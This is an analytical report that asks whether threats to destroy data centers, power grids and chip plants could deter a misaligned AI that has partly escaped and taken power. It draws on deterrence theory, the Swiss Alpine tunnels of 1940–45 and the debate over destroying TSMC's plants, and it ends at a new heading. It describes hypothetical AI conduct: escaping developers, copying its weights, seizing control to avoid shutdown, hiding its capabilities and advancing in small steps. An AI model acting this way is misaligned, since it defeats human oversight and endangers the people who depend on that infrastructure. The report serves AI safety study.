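# Threatening to destroy data centers, power grids and chip plants to deter an AI that has partly taken over

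## What the threat is and when it would deter

A scorched-earth threat is a threat to destroy something valuable to both sides, including one's own property, if the other side goes further. The name comes from retreating armies that burned crops and bridges so that the invader couldn't use them. Here, people would threaten to destroy the data centers, power grids and chip factories that AI systems rely on, in order to deter an AI system that had escaped human control and begun to take power. Carrying out the threat would also badly hurt the people making it, because they depend on the same electricity and computers. Whether it could still deter such a system is an open question, and little has been written about it.

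A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Running the model takes compute, meaning the chips and machines used to train and run AI systems. The machines need electricity and cooling, and the chips eventually fail and have to be replaced with new ones from fabs, the factories that make computer chips. Someone who cannot find and delete every copy of a model may still be able to destroy the infrastructure that the copies need to run.

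Safety researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Most writing on misaligned AI is about how to prevent a takeover or what follows a successful one. Few authors have studied a partial takeover, in which people still hold something the AI needs. The closest work is recent game-theoretic models of bargaining between people and a powerful AI, and the much older theory of nuclear deterrence. Both address other cases, so applying their results here takes some inference.

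### A partly victorious AI

Suppose that a misaligned AI has escaped from its developer. Copies of it run in data centers in several countries, some on machines rented through front companies and others on machines it has taken over from their administrators. It has money, reads the mail of several governments, runs the software of many firms and has people working for it, some of whom don't know who they work for. But it still needs people to mine copper, replace burnt-out transformers and build chip plants. People also staff the power stations and grid control rooms, and repair the machines the AI runs on. Such an AI is partly victorious because it has escaped human control and gained real power but still depends on infrastructure that people run or can destroy.

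For this AI, going further would mean taking the step after which people could no longer resist, such as disabling their armed forces or replacing the human workers who keep its power supply running. Holding back would mean keeping what it has and leaving the rest to people. Saying that the AI "wants" or "believes" something need not imply that it has an inner life. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) treats an AI's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does, and that definition is enough here.

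Governments could order the destruction, armed forces could carry it out at home or abroad, and the companies and engineers who operate the plants could disable their own equipment. Operators could act quickly but would be destroying their livelihoods on their own judgment. A government can speak for a whole country, but its authority ends at the border, and the AI may have entered the networks that carry its orders. In Mohseni's bargaining model, when the AI can get an input from any of several identical groups of people, no single group gains leverage from supplying it. By the same logic, one country would gain little leverage by threatening to destroy its own data centers if the AI could move its work to another country's.

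### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening harm afterwards, while deterrence by denial discourages it by making it unlikely to succeed. The political scientist Glenn Snyder contrasted the two in a 1959 monograph. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* compares denial to taking the valuables out of a parked car, which makes a thief turn to an easier target without the owner threatening anyone.

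*Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao 2019) distinguishes the two kinds of deterrence by what they damage. Denial disrupts the aggressor's military forces, while punishment makes aggression less worthwhile by damaging civilian goods that the aggressor values. The paper is about ordinary wars, but one can infer that the distinction is less clear for an AI, which would fight using data centers and, for many goals, also use them afterwards. The scorched-earth threat is punishment in form, because people announce a penalty and impose it only if the AI goes further, but carrying it out might also stop the AI's advance. To the extent that it did, people would gain something from the destruction besides revenge.

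### Threats that would ruin their maker

A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would ruin whoever made it. Once the other side has done what the threat was meant to prevent, carrying it out hurts the threatener and often brings no benefit, and both sides can see this in advance. The economist Thomas Schelling made this problem central to his work. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) notes that someone who makes a promise has to carry it out if it works, while someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only if the other side ignores it.

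One remedy he describes is commitment, in which the threatener arranges beforehand that it will have to act, or will plainly want to. American troops in Europe served as a "trip wire" of this kind. Their acknowledged purpose was to convince Soviet leaders that a war there would involve the United States whether or not it wanted to fight at the time. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system through which a small crew in a buried bunker could order the remaining missiles to fire if sensors registered nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed. Perimeter made retaliation more certain, but the Soviet government kept it secret, so it can have done little to strengthen American leaders' belief that the Soviet Union would retaliate.

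Schelling turns to threats that leave something to chance when nobody would believe a firm commitment. The threatener takes a step that raises the risk of disaster for both sides, and neither side fully controls what happens next. He sees limited war between nuclear powers as such a step because, besides the damage it does, it raises the odds of a general war that nobody has decided on. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells an example from his later book *Arms and Influence*, in which two climbers roped together quarrel at the edge of a crevasse. Neither could credibly threaten to jump, but either could move to where both might slip. Against an AI, the equivalent might be a partial shutdown or a limited strike, after which nobody could be sure where the destruction would end.

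Threats of this kind are risky even when they work. Schelling imagines a driver who floors the accelerator to make an armed hitchhiker throw his gun out of the window. The car may crash before the hitchhiker has time to comply. Any standing arrangement for destroying a power grid quickly would carry the same sort of risk, because a false alarm or a misread order could set it off.

He also points out that to prove a threat is real, the threatener may have to reveal the means to carry it out, which helps the other side prepare. People who showed an AI which of its sites they could destroy would also be telling it which sites to protect.

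### Five conditions

A threat to destroy infrastructure would have to meet five conditions to deter an AI that has partly taken over. The list is original to this report, though the literature supports each condition.

- Dependence: the AI would lose a large part of what it values if people destroyed the infrastructure.
- Reach: people can in fact destroy it, including sites abroad or underground. Copying the AI to more places erodes reach, and so does hardening, which means protecting a site so that an attack does less damage, for example by burying it or giving it its own power.
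- Credibility: the AI believes that people would carry the threat out.
- Assurance: the AI believes that people will spare it if it holds back. A punishment that falls on the AI either way gives it no reason to stop.
- Time: the other conditions last long enough to be of use.

In Mohseni's model, people have two sources of leverage over an AI that does not care about them: the share of its output that it would lose without human labor, institutions and infrastructure, and the harm that people can do to it if bargaining breaks down. People stay as well off as they were before AI only if the two together exceed the share of resources needed to keep them that well off. When the AI no longer needs anything from people, only the power to harm it remains, and Mohseni recommends preserving that power. A scorched-earth threat would be one way to do so.

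But Mohseni expects both sources to shrink as AI grows more capable, because the AI will need people less and the same damage will be smaller next to what it can produce. The model assumes this without proving it. If it holds, there is a second difficulty. An AI that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it has outgrown them, so people have a reason to act while they still can. An AI that understood this would have reason to doubt any assurance that holding back would save it.

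### Thompson's sanctions game

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, works out in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) when people would actually punish an AI that steals from them. His AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own, to make as many paperclips as possible. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can do nothing or, at some loss to themselves, punish it with measures such as fines, caps on electricity and compute, or loss of internet access. Each outcome has a payoff for each side.

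| What happens | The AI's payoff | People's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI trades | E | their best |
| The AI steals and people do nothing | S, its best | a loss of H |
| The AI steals and people punish | a loss of P | a loss of C |

Thompson solves the game backwards, starting after the AI has stolen. People then punish it only if the harm to them from punishing, C, is smaller than the harm from doing nothing, H. If C is smaller than H, the AI expects punishment and trades instead, because trading leaves it better off than stealing and being punished. If C is larger than H, the AI expects no punishment and steals. No announcement by people changes this result, because the AI considers only what they would want to do after the theft.

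The scorched-earth threat fits Thompson's game, except that people would lose more by carrying it out. In the game, people take back the zinc when they punish, whereas people who had destroyed their own grid would recover little, so their C would be very large. They would still carry out the threat if letting the AI go further meant something worse, such as human extinction, but not over a smaller loss. An AI could therefore avoid punishment by advancing in small steps, each less harmful than a blackout. Thompson does not discuss such tactics, though he does observe that people may rationally tolerate some harm from an AI, as societies tolerate some crime.

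In his game, the threat is credible without any special device whenever C is smaller than H. Schelling's commitments and risks are for the opposite case, in which people would rather not punish when the time comes.

Thompson includes sanctions only while the AI is moderately powerful. Once it is far stronger than any government, he assumes that it can undo or evade whatever people try. Punishing it would then only add to people's losses, so they never do it. He considers three other restraints: people could flee to rival AIs, a dominant AI has an interest in taxing people over many years instead of taking everything at once, and people could produce only enough for themselves until the AI pays in advance. Refusing to produce resembles the scorched-earth threat but does much less harm, since it destroys nothing. However, it works only on an AI that still wants what people make.

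### How likely the destruction must be

Thompson's AI knows whether people will punish, but a real one would have to guess, and some of it might survive. The following calculation, which is this report's own, adds both features. Let S be what the AI gains by going further and E what it gains by holding back. Let s be the surviving share, the fraction of what the AI values that it would keep after the destruction, and let q be the AI's estimate of the chance that people carry out the threat.

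If the AI goes further, it gets S with probability 1 - q and sS with probability q, so its expected gain is (1 - q)S + qsS. Holding back yields E. The threat deters the AI only if E is the larger, which rearranges to:

q > (1 - E/S) / (1 - s)

With S = 100 and E = 60, the threat deters the AI only if it puts the chance of destruction above 0.44 when a tenth of what it values would survive, or above 0.8 when half would. Once the surviving share reaches 0.6, no threat works, because the AI would do at least as well after the destruction as by holding back. The table gives the value q must exceed for this AI and for two others, one that gains almost nothing by holding back and one that gains almost everything.

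| Surviving share s | E = 5 | E = 60 | E = 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | no threat works | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | no threat works | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | no threat works | no threat works | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | no threat works | no threat works | 0.50 |

The true value of s would depend on how many copies were out of reach and how long they could run without human industry. The threshold is Schelling's in different notation. He sets the other side's payoff at 0 for complying, 1 for defying unpunished and -X for defying and being punished, and finds that the chance of punishment must exceed 1/(1 + X) to deter.

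Schelling also gives a formula for the highest chance of destruction worth threatening. Some threats fail whatever their size, because the message does not arrive or the threatener has misjudged the adversary. If that happens one time in ten, and carrying out the threat would harm people ten times as much as its success would benefit them, the limit is 0.9. A chance of 0.44 is enough to deter the AI in the middle column, with a tenth surviving, so a threat between 0.44 and 0.9 is worth making. If the harm is fifty times the benefit, the limit drops to 0.18, and no threat that would deter this AI is worth making. Raising the chance of destruction until the AI is deterred can therefore leave people worse off than making no threat.

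Weak assurance also makes the AI harder to deter. Suppose the AI with E = 60 and s = 0.1 thinks there is a one-in-four chance that people will destroy the infrastructure even if it holds back. Its expected gain from holding back falls from 60 to 46.5, and the threshold rises from 0.44 to 0.59.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) isolates this effect in a model with a different structure. An AI earns a fixed reward at each step and runs a constant risk that people will shut it down, even if it cooperates. It can remove the risk for good by seizing control, which always succeeds in the model but brings a one-time loss of reward. Suppose the risk is 1 percent per step and the AI values each step's reward at 99 percent of the one before. Cooperating is then worth about 50 steps' reward and seizing control is worth 99 minus the loss,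 so the AI does better by seizing control unless the loss exceeds about 49 steps' reward. If the risk under cooperation is zero, cooperating is worth 100, and the AI has no reason to seize control even if doing so brings no loss. A threat deters to the extent that it makes the AI's prospects worse if it goes further than if it does not, so a threat that also hangs over a compliant AI loses part of its force.

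### Whether deterrence applies to an AI at all

Deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behavior to avoid punishment. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (November 2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet, all affiliated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, argue that an uncontrolled, self-preserving AI is unlikely to share those incentives. They add that once such a system can replicate and secure its own compute or energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect. They conclude that the threat of retaliation cannot coerce it, and they call for monitoring, tighter secrecy about defensive practices and response teams that stand ready in advance. The argument takes up one paragraph of a paper on national defense and is not supported by a formal model.

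Thompson's paper does not mention theirs, but it offers an answer to the point about incentives. He argues that an AI will look for the least wasteful way to reach its final goal, whatever that goal is, because waste leaves fewer resources for the goal itself. He suggests that economizing may be as common among capable AIs as self-preservation. If acting against people would bring a credible punishment, an AI that economizes will take the expected losses into account even if it cares nothing for the people making the threat. The objection's description of the AI as "self-preserving" supports his argument, since a system that acts to preserve itself has something to lose.

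The two papers hardly disagree about replication. An AI with its own compute and energy, spread across places that people cannot reach, has a large surviving share, and Thompson gives up on sanctions at about the same point. The papers disagree mainly about an AI that people can still reach. Whether the threat would deter that AI depends on what it wants.

Thompson is right about an AI whose goal needs working machines for a long time and which can get much of what it wants while people keep the rest. The clearest case is a goal that a limited amount of resources can satisfy, as in the last column of the table, where even a small chance of destruction is enough to deter the AI. Generous and colleagues are right about an AI for which holding back is nearly worthless. Mohseni calls a goal insatiable when the AI's gain from one more unit of resources keeps growing, without bound, relative to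 what the unit is worth to people. If an AI with such a goal sees anything short of full control as failure, it belongs in the column where E is 5, and it would gamble against almost certain destruction. Generous and colleagues are also right about an AI whose goal is complete once a copy of its weights survives somewhere, and about one that wants the destruction itself. Schelling similarly distinguished burglars who steal for money from those who steal for fun and are "beyond reach of any threat" of ordinary size.

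Patience can make an AI easier or harder to deter. Thompson finds that a patient AI treats people better because it has more future income to protect, and he warns against building AIs that care only about the short term. Saklakov finds that a more far-sighted AI has a stronger reason to seize control. The findings differ because Thompson's AI keeps its income by restraining itself, while Saklakov's faces the same risk of shutdown however it acts. Patience therefore helps deterrence only when the AI has good assurance that it will be left alone if it behaves.

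Developers might shape an AI's goals in advance so that threats do less harm. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes tests of one approach, which gives an AI agent an additional goal that draws threats away from anything its owner cares about. The tests compared four methods of making a language model respond to threats against this substitute as it would to threats against the real thing. Further training and a three-step prompting procedure worked about equally well. In principle, such a goal would let people threaten an AI with the loss of something they could destroy without damaging infrastructure they depend on. But a misaligned AI has goals its developers didn't intend, so it might lack the substitute goal.

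People would also have to choose their threat without knowing which kind of AI they faced. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that failures of information are especially likely between people and AIs because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Mohseni adds that if people would halt a highly capable AI once they recognized it, that AI has a reason to hide its capabilities, whether or not it is aligned. An AI that had partly taken over could have the same reason to hide how much of itself would survive the threatened destruction, and people could keep relying on a threat that no longer worked.

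## Switzerland's threat to blow up its Alpine rail tunnels, 1940–1945

After France fell in June 1940, neutral Switzerland was almost surrounded by Germany, Italy and territory they controlled. Swiss commanders had no hope of defeating the German army. But much of the trade between Germany and Italy travelled on two Swiss rail routes under the Alps, and Swiss leaders signaled that they would destroy the tunnels if Germany invaded. Germany drew up invasion plans but never used them. The case is similar in form to a scorched-earth threat against an AI because the weaker side prepared to destroy something of its own that the stronger side relied on.

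### What the tunnels carried

The Gotthard line opened in 1882. The second route, through the Lötschberg and Simplon tunnels, was complete by 1913. Both were electrified, and nearly all of the line from Basel to the Italian border at Chiasso had two tracks. The Brenner line through Austria, their main rival, had one track.

Italy's need for coal made these routes vital. Its own mines met only a fifth of its demand, and three quarters of its coal imports came by sea until the summer of 1940, when the British blockade forced the trade onto the railways. The figures below come from *Switzerland, National Socialism and the Second World War* (2002), by the Independent Commission of Experts. The Swiss parliament created the commission in 1996 to investigate the country's wartime conduct, and it is often called the Bergier Commission after its chairman.

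| Year | Coal sent through Switzerland to Italy (million tons) | All Italian coal imports (million tons) | Swiss share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 1.4 | 11.9 | 12% |
| 1939 | 1.8 | 11.0 | 17% |
| 1940 | 4.8 | 13.6 | 35% |
| 1941 | 5.8 | 11.4 | 51% |
| 1942 | 5.1 | 10.7 | 48% |
| 1943 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 54% |
| 1944 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 62% |

Up to 30 trains a day passed through the Gotthard tunnel and about 12 through the Simplon. Most German weapons went by the Brenner Pass instead. Until the autumn of 1943, Italian industry, transport and households burned most of the coal the trains carried. German forces then occupied northern and central Italy and took nearly all of it.

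### The threat and the preparations behind it

On 14 June 1940, the day German troops entered Paris, the retailer and member of parliament Gottlieb Duttweiler wrote to General Henri Guisan, the commander of the Swiss army. He proposed placing explosives along all 15 kilometers of the Gotthard tunnel as a threat, and he did not want the plan kept entirely secret. The newspaper article *In seiner ganzen Länge sprengen* ("Blow it up along its whole length"; Tobler, 2016) quotes Duttweiler's estimate that the Gotthard carried 26 coal trains a day and the Brenner about a quarter as much. He probably overstated the Gotthard traffic, since 26 trains a day would be some 7 million tons a year, more than all the Swiss lines together carried in any year of the war. Five days before Duttweiler's letter, Karl Kobelt, who later joined the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, had made a similar proposal.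 Kobelt argued that Germany would have a strong reason not to invade if repairing the line took "weeks or months".

Guisan disagreed, saying at a secret meeting on 22 June that the Axis valued Switzerland as a transit country with undamaged railways, and that preparing to wreck them would probably lead the Axis to threaten an invasion. Duttweiler's scheme would also have cost 59 million francs and taken about two years. Britain refused to supply the explosives, and the Swiss dropped the scheme.

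Army planners kept the underlying idea. Also on 22 June, the deputy chief of staff for operations advised making the Alpine routes so unusable that an invader could not restore them "within a foreseeable period", according to *Civil-military relations in low-intensity conflict* (Wegmueller, 1994), a Swiss colonel's thesis based on army archives. Progress was slow because the work was difficult, expensive and dangerous for passing trains, and because the railway lobby opposed it. The Independent Commission of Experts found that the army did not mine the tunnels until the summer of 1942, and then only partially. Farquet (2022), in *Neutral Switzerland, Summer 1940*, says that the army completed the scheme that year. On either account, the demolitions were not ready when the danger of invasion was greatest.

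It is unclear whether Guisan, who commanded the army under instructions from the Federal Council, could have ordered the demolition alone, or whether an officer at a tunnel could have acted after losing contact with headquarters. This mattered because Guisan's main worry at the end of 1941 was a surprise attack, which might follow if Switzerland refused to carry Axis troops. He assured the government that foreign powers knew how heavily the army guarded the lines. Wegmueller disputes this, saying that only four reinforced infantry regiments were on duty apart from the cavalry.

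The Germans seem to have believed the threat anyway. The Independent Commission of Experts concluded that from 1940 on they apparently thought the Swiss had already mined the tunnels. In August 1940 the French ambassador in Bern reported that the Swiss were determined to blow up both tunnels if Germany attacked, and that Germany could not ignore this. A few weeks later Ernst von Weizsäcker, the senior official at the German Foreign Ministry and a former envoy to Bern, wrote to Foreign Minister Joachim von Ribbentrop that Switzerland could not seriously resist an attack but "would probably blow up the Gotthard and Simplon tunnels". Tobler takes the letter as proof that Duttweiler's idea had reached Hitler, but it went to Ribbentrop, and the lines Tobler quotes do not mention Duttweiler.

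### The withdrawal to the Alps

On 12 July 1940 Guisan presented the government with a plan to concentrate the army in the Alps, in what became known as the National Redoubt. The army had begun sending most of its soldiers home the week before, cutting its strength from 450,000 to about 150,000. An invader would face a long mountain campaign and could not count on capturing the railways intact.

The plan gave up the lowlands, which held most of the Swiss population, the main cities and much of the industry. Lieutenant General Prisi, who commanded one of the army's corps, objected that abandoning three quarters of the country would defend the army and not the nation. Wegmueller thinks Prisi overlooked the plan's purpose, which was to prevent an attack, but he shares the critics' doubt that the troops in the mountains would have kept fighting. They might have lost the will to go on if the Germans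 had terrorized civilians in the lowlands. Those civilians would not have decided whether to fight on or destroy the tunnels. Officers went on criticizing the Redoubt until the war ended.

Farquet sees the army's withdrawal to the Redoubt mainly as appeasement. Germany wanted Switzerland to demobilize, and the Redoubt let the Swiss do so while appearing to resist. He says the German army did not consider the Redoubt a serious military obstacle in 1940, because German troops could have besieged the mountains. But he accepts that putting the Swiss army near the Gotthard also served as a warning about the railway. German opinion of the Redoubt may have improved as the Swiss built fortifications. A German High Command document of September 1942 estimated that the Swiss army could hold out there "for a lengthy period".

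### What kept Germany out

German officers began planning an invasion of Switzerland on 25 June 1940, in a series of studies called Operation Tannenbaum. In six of the eight plans, the force needed was between 9 and 11.5 divisions. Farquet infers from the plans that the Swiss army did little to deter Germany, since the planners expected to win and didn't pay the army much attention. They stopped work on the plans in November.

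Farquet gives three main reasons why the attack on Switzerland never came. Germany had little to gain from it after defeating France, and Hitler needed his troops first against Britain and then in the east. Italy preferred to keep a neutral country between itself and Germany. Finally, both powers wanted the Alpine trade to continue. Farquet calls this trade Switzerland's real asset and gives almost no weight to financial services.

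The German historian Stefan Schäfer takes the danger more seriously. According to Swissinfo's *Fall of France saved Switzerland from Nazi invasion*, he found that in October 1940 German commanders approved a plan for a surprise attack at the start of 1941. But he too credits Switzerland's escape mainly to events outside the country. He thinks Germany would have attacked to reach southern France if the French campaign had continued.

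The Independent Commission of Experts warned against underestimating the tunnels' deterrent effect but gave more weight to other parts of Swiss policy, including the goods and services Switzerland supplied. It concluded that German leaders valued rail transit more than Swiss arms or electricity and almost as much as Swiss financial services. Between 1940 and 1945 the German central bank sold gold worth 1.2 billion francs to the Swiss National Bank for francs and other foreign currency. The commission also found that the Swiss government lent 1.3 billion francs so that Swiss firms could export without payment risks, and that these loans, as Swissinfo reported, helped the Axis pay for Swiss weapons.

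The timing is evidence against the idea that Swiss finance and arms exports kept Germany from invading in 1940. The Swiss National Bank bought only 27 million francs' worth of German gold between March and May of that year, and until June Swiss arms exports went almost entirely to Britain and France. Both may have given Germany reasons to leave Switzerland alone later in the war, but German planners had already set the invasion aside by the end of 1940.

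The tunnels could have restrained Germany in two ways. Germany benefited every day from trains that ran because Switzerland was at peace, and it risked losing them if the Swiss carried out their threat. There is plenty of evidence for the benefit but little that the threat itself influenced decisions. The clearest German document is the letter from Weizsäcker, a diplomat who did not command troops. Fighting in the Alps could also have closed the lines for some time without any deliberate demolition. The threat probably gave Germany one more reason not to invade, but nothing shows that it was decisive.

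### The five conditions in the Swiss case

Italy depended on the rail route through Switzerland, which carried about half its imported coal from 1941 on. Germany's dependence was more indirect, because it used the route to supply Italy, an ally it needed in the war.

Germany also got most of what it wanted without invading. In the previous section's formula, E, the gain from holding back, was close to S, the gain from going further, so even a modest chance of demolition could have deterred it. Suppose that only the coal mattered and that capturing the tunnels intact would have added a twentieth to what Germany already gained. In 1941 about half the coal came by other routes. If demolition had shut the Swiss lines for good, Germany would have been deterred if it put the chance of demolition above 10 percent. If engineers could have reopened the lines in three months, Italy would have lost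 only about an eighth of a year's supply, and the threshold would have risen to 40 percent. The gain from invading is assumed, but the comparison shows why Kobelt and the army staff cared so much about repair time.

On paper, Switzerland had good access to both tunnels. The Gotthard lay entirely inside the country, and the Swiss held the northern end of the Simplon, whose southern end was in Italy. In practice, missing charges and a thin guard left both tunnels open to a surprise attack until at least 1942.

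The threat was easier to believe than many scorched-earth threats because the Swiss would have lost their independence in an invasion whether or not they destroyed the tunnels. Demolition would have brought them further harm, including reprisals and the loss of a supply route, but it would also have removed one of the reasons to invade, so the threat was partly deterrence by denial.

Assurance was the condition the Swiss met best. An agreement of 1907 guaranteed transit, and the Swiss kept coal trains running until the last months of the war, so Germany had good reason to think it could keep using the tunnels as long as it did not invade. According to the Independent Commission of Experts, the Swiss never used the coal traffic as leverage in economic negotiations. At the end of June 1940, Hans Richard Hemmen, who led the German side in trade talks, had warned that obstructing transit would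 be a cause for war.

But because of this restraint, the threat protected Switzerland only against invasion. Germany cut its coal deliveries to Switzerland sharply from 11 June, and in August the Swiss signed a trade agreement with restrictions on commerce with Britain that Farquet considers incompatible with neutrality. The Swiss would not have blown up the Gotthard tunnel over trade restrictions. An AI could likewise advance in steps too small to trigger the threatened destruction.

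By the end of the war, a Swiss threat to destroy the Simplon tunnel would no longer have deterred Germany, which had lost its own use for the tunnel and wanted to deny it to the Allies. The Swiss stopped transit completely in March 1945. That month Hitler ordered his retreating forces to leave infrastructure unusable for the Allies, and a German unit was already preparing to blow up the tunnel's southern entrance. According to the Swiss National Museum's *Showdown at the Simplon* (2020), the unit made little progress, and Swiss intelligence thought complete destruction unlikely. Italian partisans working with the Swiss secret service burned the unit's explosives on 22 April.

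### Differences between Germany and an AI

Germany could not have built a new tunnel under the Alps in time to matter, and the Brenner line could not have carried all the traffic. The share of traffic that would have survived the demolitions depended on geography and the speed of repairs. An AI, by contrast, could copy its weights while it negotiated, increasing the share of its operations that would survive.

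Switzerland also controlled both tunnels and could close them without another government's consent, whereas no single country could cut off an AI running in several countries.

The Swiss threat remained credible through two years of weak preparation because German officials misjudged what the Swiss had done. The AI described at the start reads the mail of several governments, so it might find out that charges were missing, that operators objected or that nobody had settled who could give the order. People threatening it would probably need to make real preparations before announcing the threat.

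Carrying out the threat would also harm the defenders differently in the two cases. Blowing up the tunnels would have cut Switzerland off from some of its supplies, but the lowlands would still have had farms and the power stations on the Rhine. People who destroyed their own power grid to stop an AI would lose the electricity that their water, food and hospitals depend on.

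## The proposal that Taiwan destroy its chip plants if China invades

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. In 2021 two scholars proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the plants if China invaded. Taiwan would be threatening its own most important industry, which China, the United States and much of the rest of the world also rely on, whereas Switzerland had threatened to wreck a railway whose coal trains mainly served Italy.

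### The plan

In *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, McKinney and Harris (2021) argue that the United States can no longer rely on deterrence by denial, because China could probably conquer Taiwan even if American forces intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy contacts told them that the Chinese military aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. They also doubt that China believes the United States would start a wider war over Taiwan, which would be ruinous even for the winner. So they look for a punishment that does not require the United States to fight.

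Under their plan, Taiwan would destroy TSMC's plants once it had confirmed an invasion. They suggest an automatic trigger but do not design one. The United States and its allies would prepare to evacuate the plants' engineers, so that China would not capture their expertise either. Washington would also lead a ban on chip exports to China, and Taiwan would announce plans to strike chip plants on the mainland.

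Chinese plants made only 6 percent of the chips that China used in 2020. McKinney and Harris expected the loss of TSMC to cripple China's high-tech industries during a major war and to hurt its economy for years afterwards. They thought this would worry the Chinese Communist Party because its legitimacy depends on economic growth. Their title comes from a proverb that no egg can stay whole under a broken nest. They cite Sweden's threat in the Second World War to destroy its iron ore mines as a precedent.

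McKinney and Harris concede that none of their punishments would be enough alone, and that the plan accepts a probable Chinese conquest. Along with the threat, they would have Washington reassure China by restating that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, to make the status quo easier for China to tolerate.

McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, traces the proposal to two sources. One was the "silicon shield", an older theory that the United States would defend Taiwan to protect its own supply of chips. The other was *The Three-Body Problem*, a Chinese series of science-fiction novels in which aliens set out to invade Earth. Earth's defenders threaten to reveal the locations of both planets to a hostile universe, which would lead others to destroy both. McKinney took from the novels the idea of threatening something that would gravely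 harm both sides, and the problem of making the threat believable.

### Whether China would give up Taiwan to save the chips

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* objects that China wanted Taiwan before chips existed and would want it just as much if it were poor and agrarian. On this view, a Chinese government that chose war would already have accepted the economic cost.

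McKinney replies that the age of China's claim to Taiwan doesn't explain why China has never invaded. He thinks the drawbacks of invading have outweighed the benefits for 75 years, and that chips have been a factor for the last 25. He cites the economist Chen Wenling, who called in 2022 for China to seize TSMC, as evidence that influential Chinese thinkers share this view. He admits that such examples don't prove what China's leaders think.

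Eric Chan of the US Air Force also objected that losing the chip industry would add little to the damage any war over Taiwan would do to China. Cliff (2022) largely agrees in *Broken Nest*, a War College podcast about the article. He says that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone are worth more than 600 billion dollars a year, nearly 5 percent of its economy, and that a war would probably end them. He adds that Taiwan's value to China's leaders is mostly symbolic, so outsiders cannot calculate how much damage they would accept to take it.

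There is some evidence that chips matter more than Chan allows. Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026) relays a New York Times report on a confidential 2022 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association. The study estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut output by 16 percent in China and 11 percent in the United States. But an invasion would probably interrupt the supply even if nobody damaged the plants, so destroying them would add to China's losses only the chips it could have made in the captured plants later.

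The earlier formula for the necessary chance of destruction shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose, for illustration, that conquering Taiwan with its plants working is worth 100 to China, conquering it without them is worth 70, and peace, including the trade in chips, is worth 80. The threat then deters China if the chance of destruction is above 67 percent. But if Taiwan without its plants is worth 85, no threat to the plants can deter China, because conquest would be better than peace even if the plants were certain to be destroyed. McKinney's argument requires something like the first case, and the Council's objection assumes the second.

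Threatening to destroy chip plants might deter an AI more than it would deter China. China has reasons to want Taiwan that have nothing to do with chips, whereas most of what an AI could gain by extending its takeover might depend on having machines to run on. This would not hold for an AI that could replace the plants or whose goal needs little computing.

### Who would bear the cost

Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, rejected the idea at a Milken Institute event in 2023. By McKinney's account, she said that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy two trillion dollars in the first year and bring manufacturing to a standstill. McKinney answers that an invasion would do enormous damage anyway. Bloomberg Economics has estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost more than 10 trillion dollars, about a tenth of world output. McKinney also says Flournoy's argument implies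 that the United States would keep buying advanced chips from Chinese-occupied Taiwan.

His reply shows that Flournoy's figure overstates the extra cost of demolition, since the invasion itself would cause some of the loss. But the people deciding whether to destroy the plants would still have to consider the rest. McKinney says the threat is meant to lock in the worst outcome, because a certain loss deters better than a possible one. Once China had invaded, though, carrying out the threat would mean giving up chips that everyone, including the defenders, still needs. An automatic trigger would get around the defenders' reluctance, but a false alarm could set it off.

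Taiwanese officials have publicly rejected the proposal. Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors 'destroying TSMC' fabs if China invades Taiwan* (2024) reports that the defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said in 2023 that he would not tolerate an American attempt to destroy TSMC. He was responding to talk in Washington, where Representative Seth Moulton had raised the idea. Moulton later said the media had selectively clipped his remarks. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, had said that the United States and its allies would destroy the plants rather than let China have them. Hioe, a commentator on Taiwanese politics, calls American destruction of the plants an act of war and says such remarks help Taiwanese politicians who distrust the United States.

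McKinney blames much of the hostility on a Chinese disinformation campaign. He says the campaign claimed that the United States planned to blow up TSMC, and almost always left out that this would happen only if China invaded. He says the original idea was for Taiwan's leaders to decide, with American support. But the fear that Washington would decide also had an American source. Elbridge Colby, who later became the Pentagon's top policy official, wrote in 2023 that destroying the plants was "not just a Taiwanese decision", Datacenter Dynamics reported.

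The United States and Taiwan have different reasons to carry out the threat. In Thompson's game, people punish only when punishment hurts them less than doing nothing. If the United States did nothing, its main rival could control the best chip plants in the world. If Taiwan had already lost the war, demolition would destroy its people's jobs and main source of wealth without restoring their independence. This may be why some American politicians and advisers favored the threat while Taiwan's defense minister refused it. Similarly, governments far from an AI's data centers might be more willing to order the data centers destroyed than people living on the same power grid.

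According to the Asia Business Daily, Colby warned that if Taiwan did not show it was willing to destroy TSMC, China would see its resolve as weak and become more likely to invade.

### Whether captured plants would work

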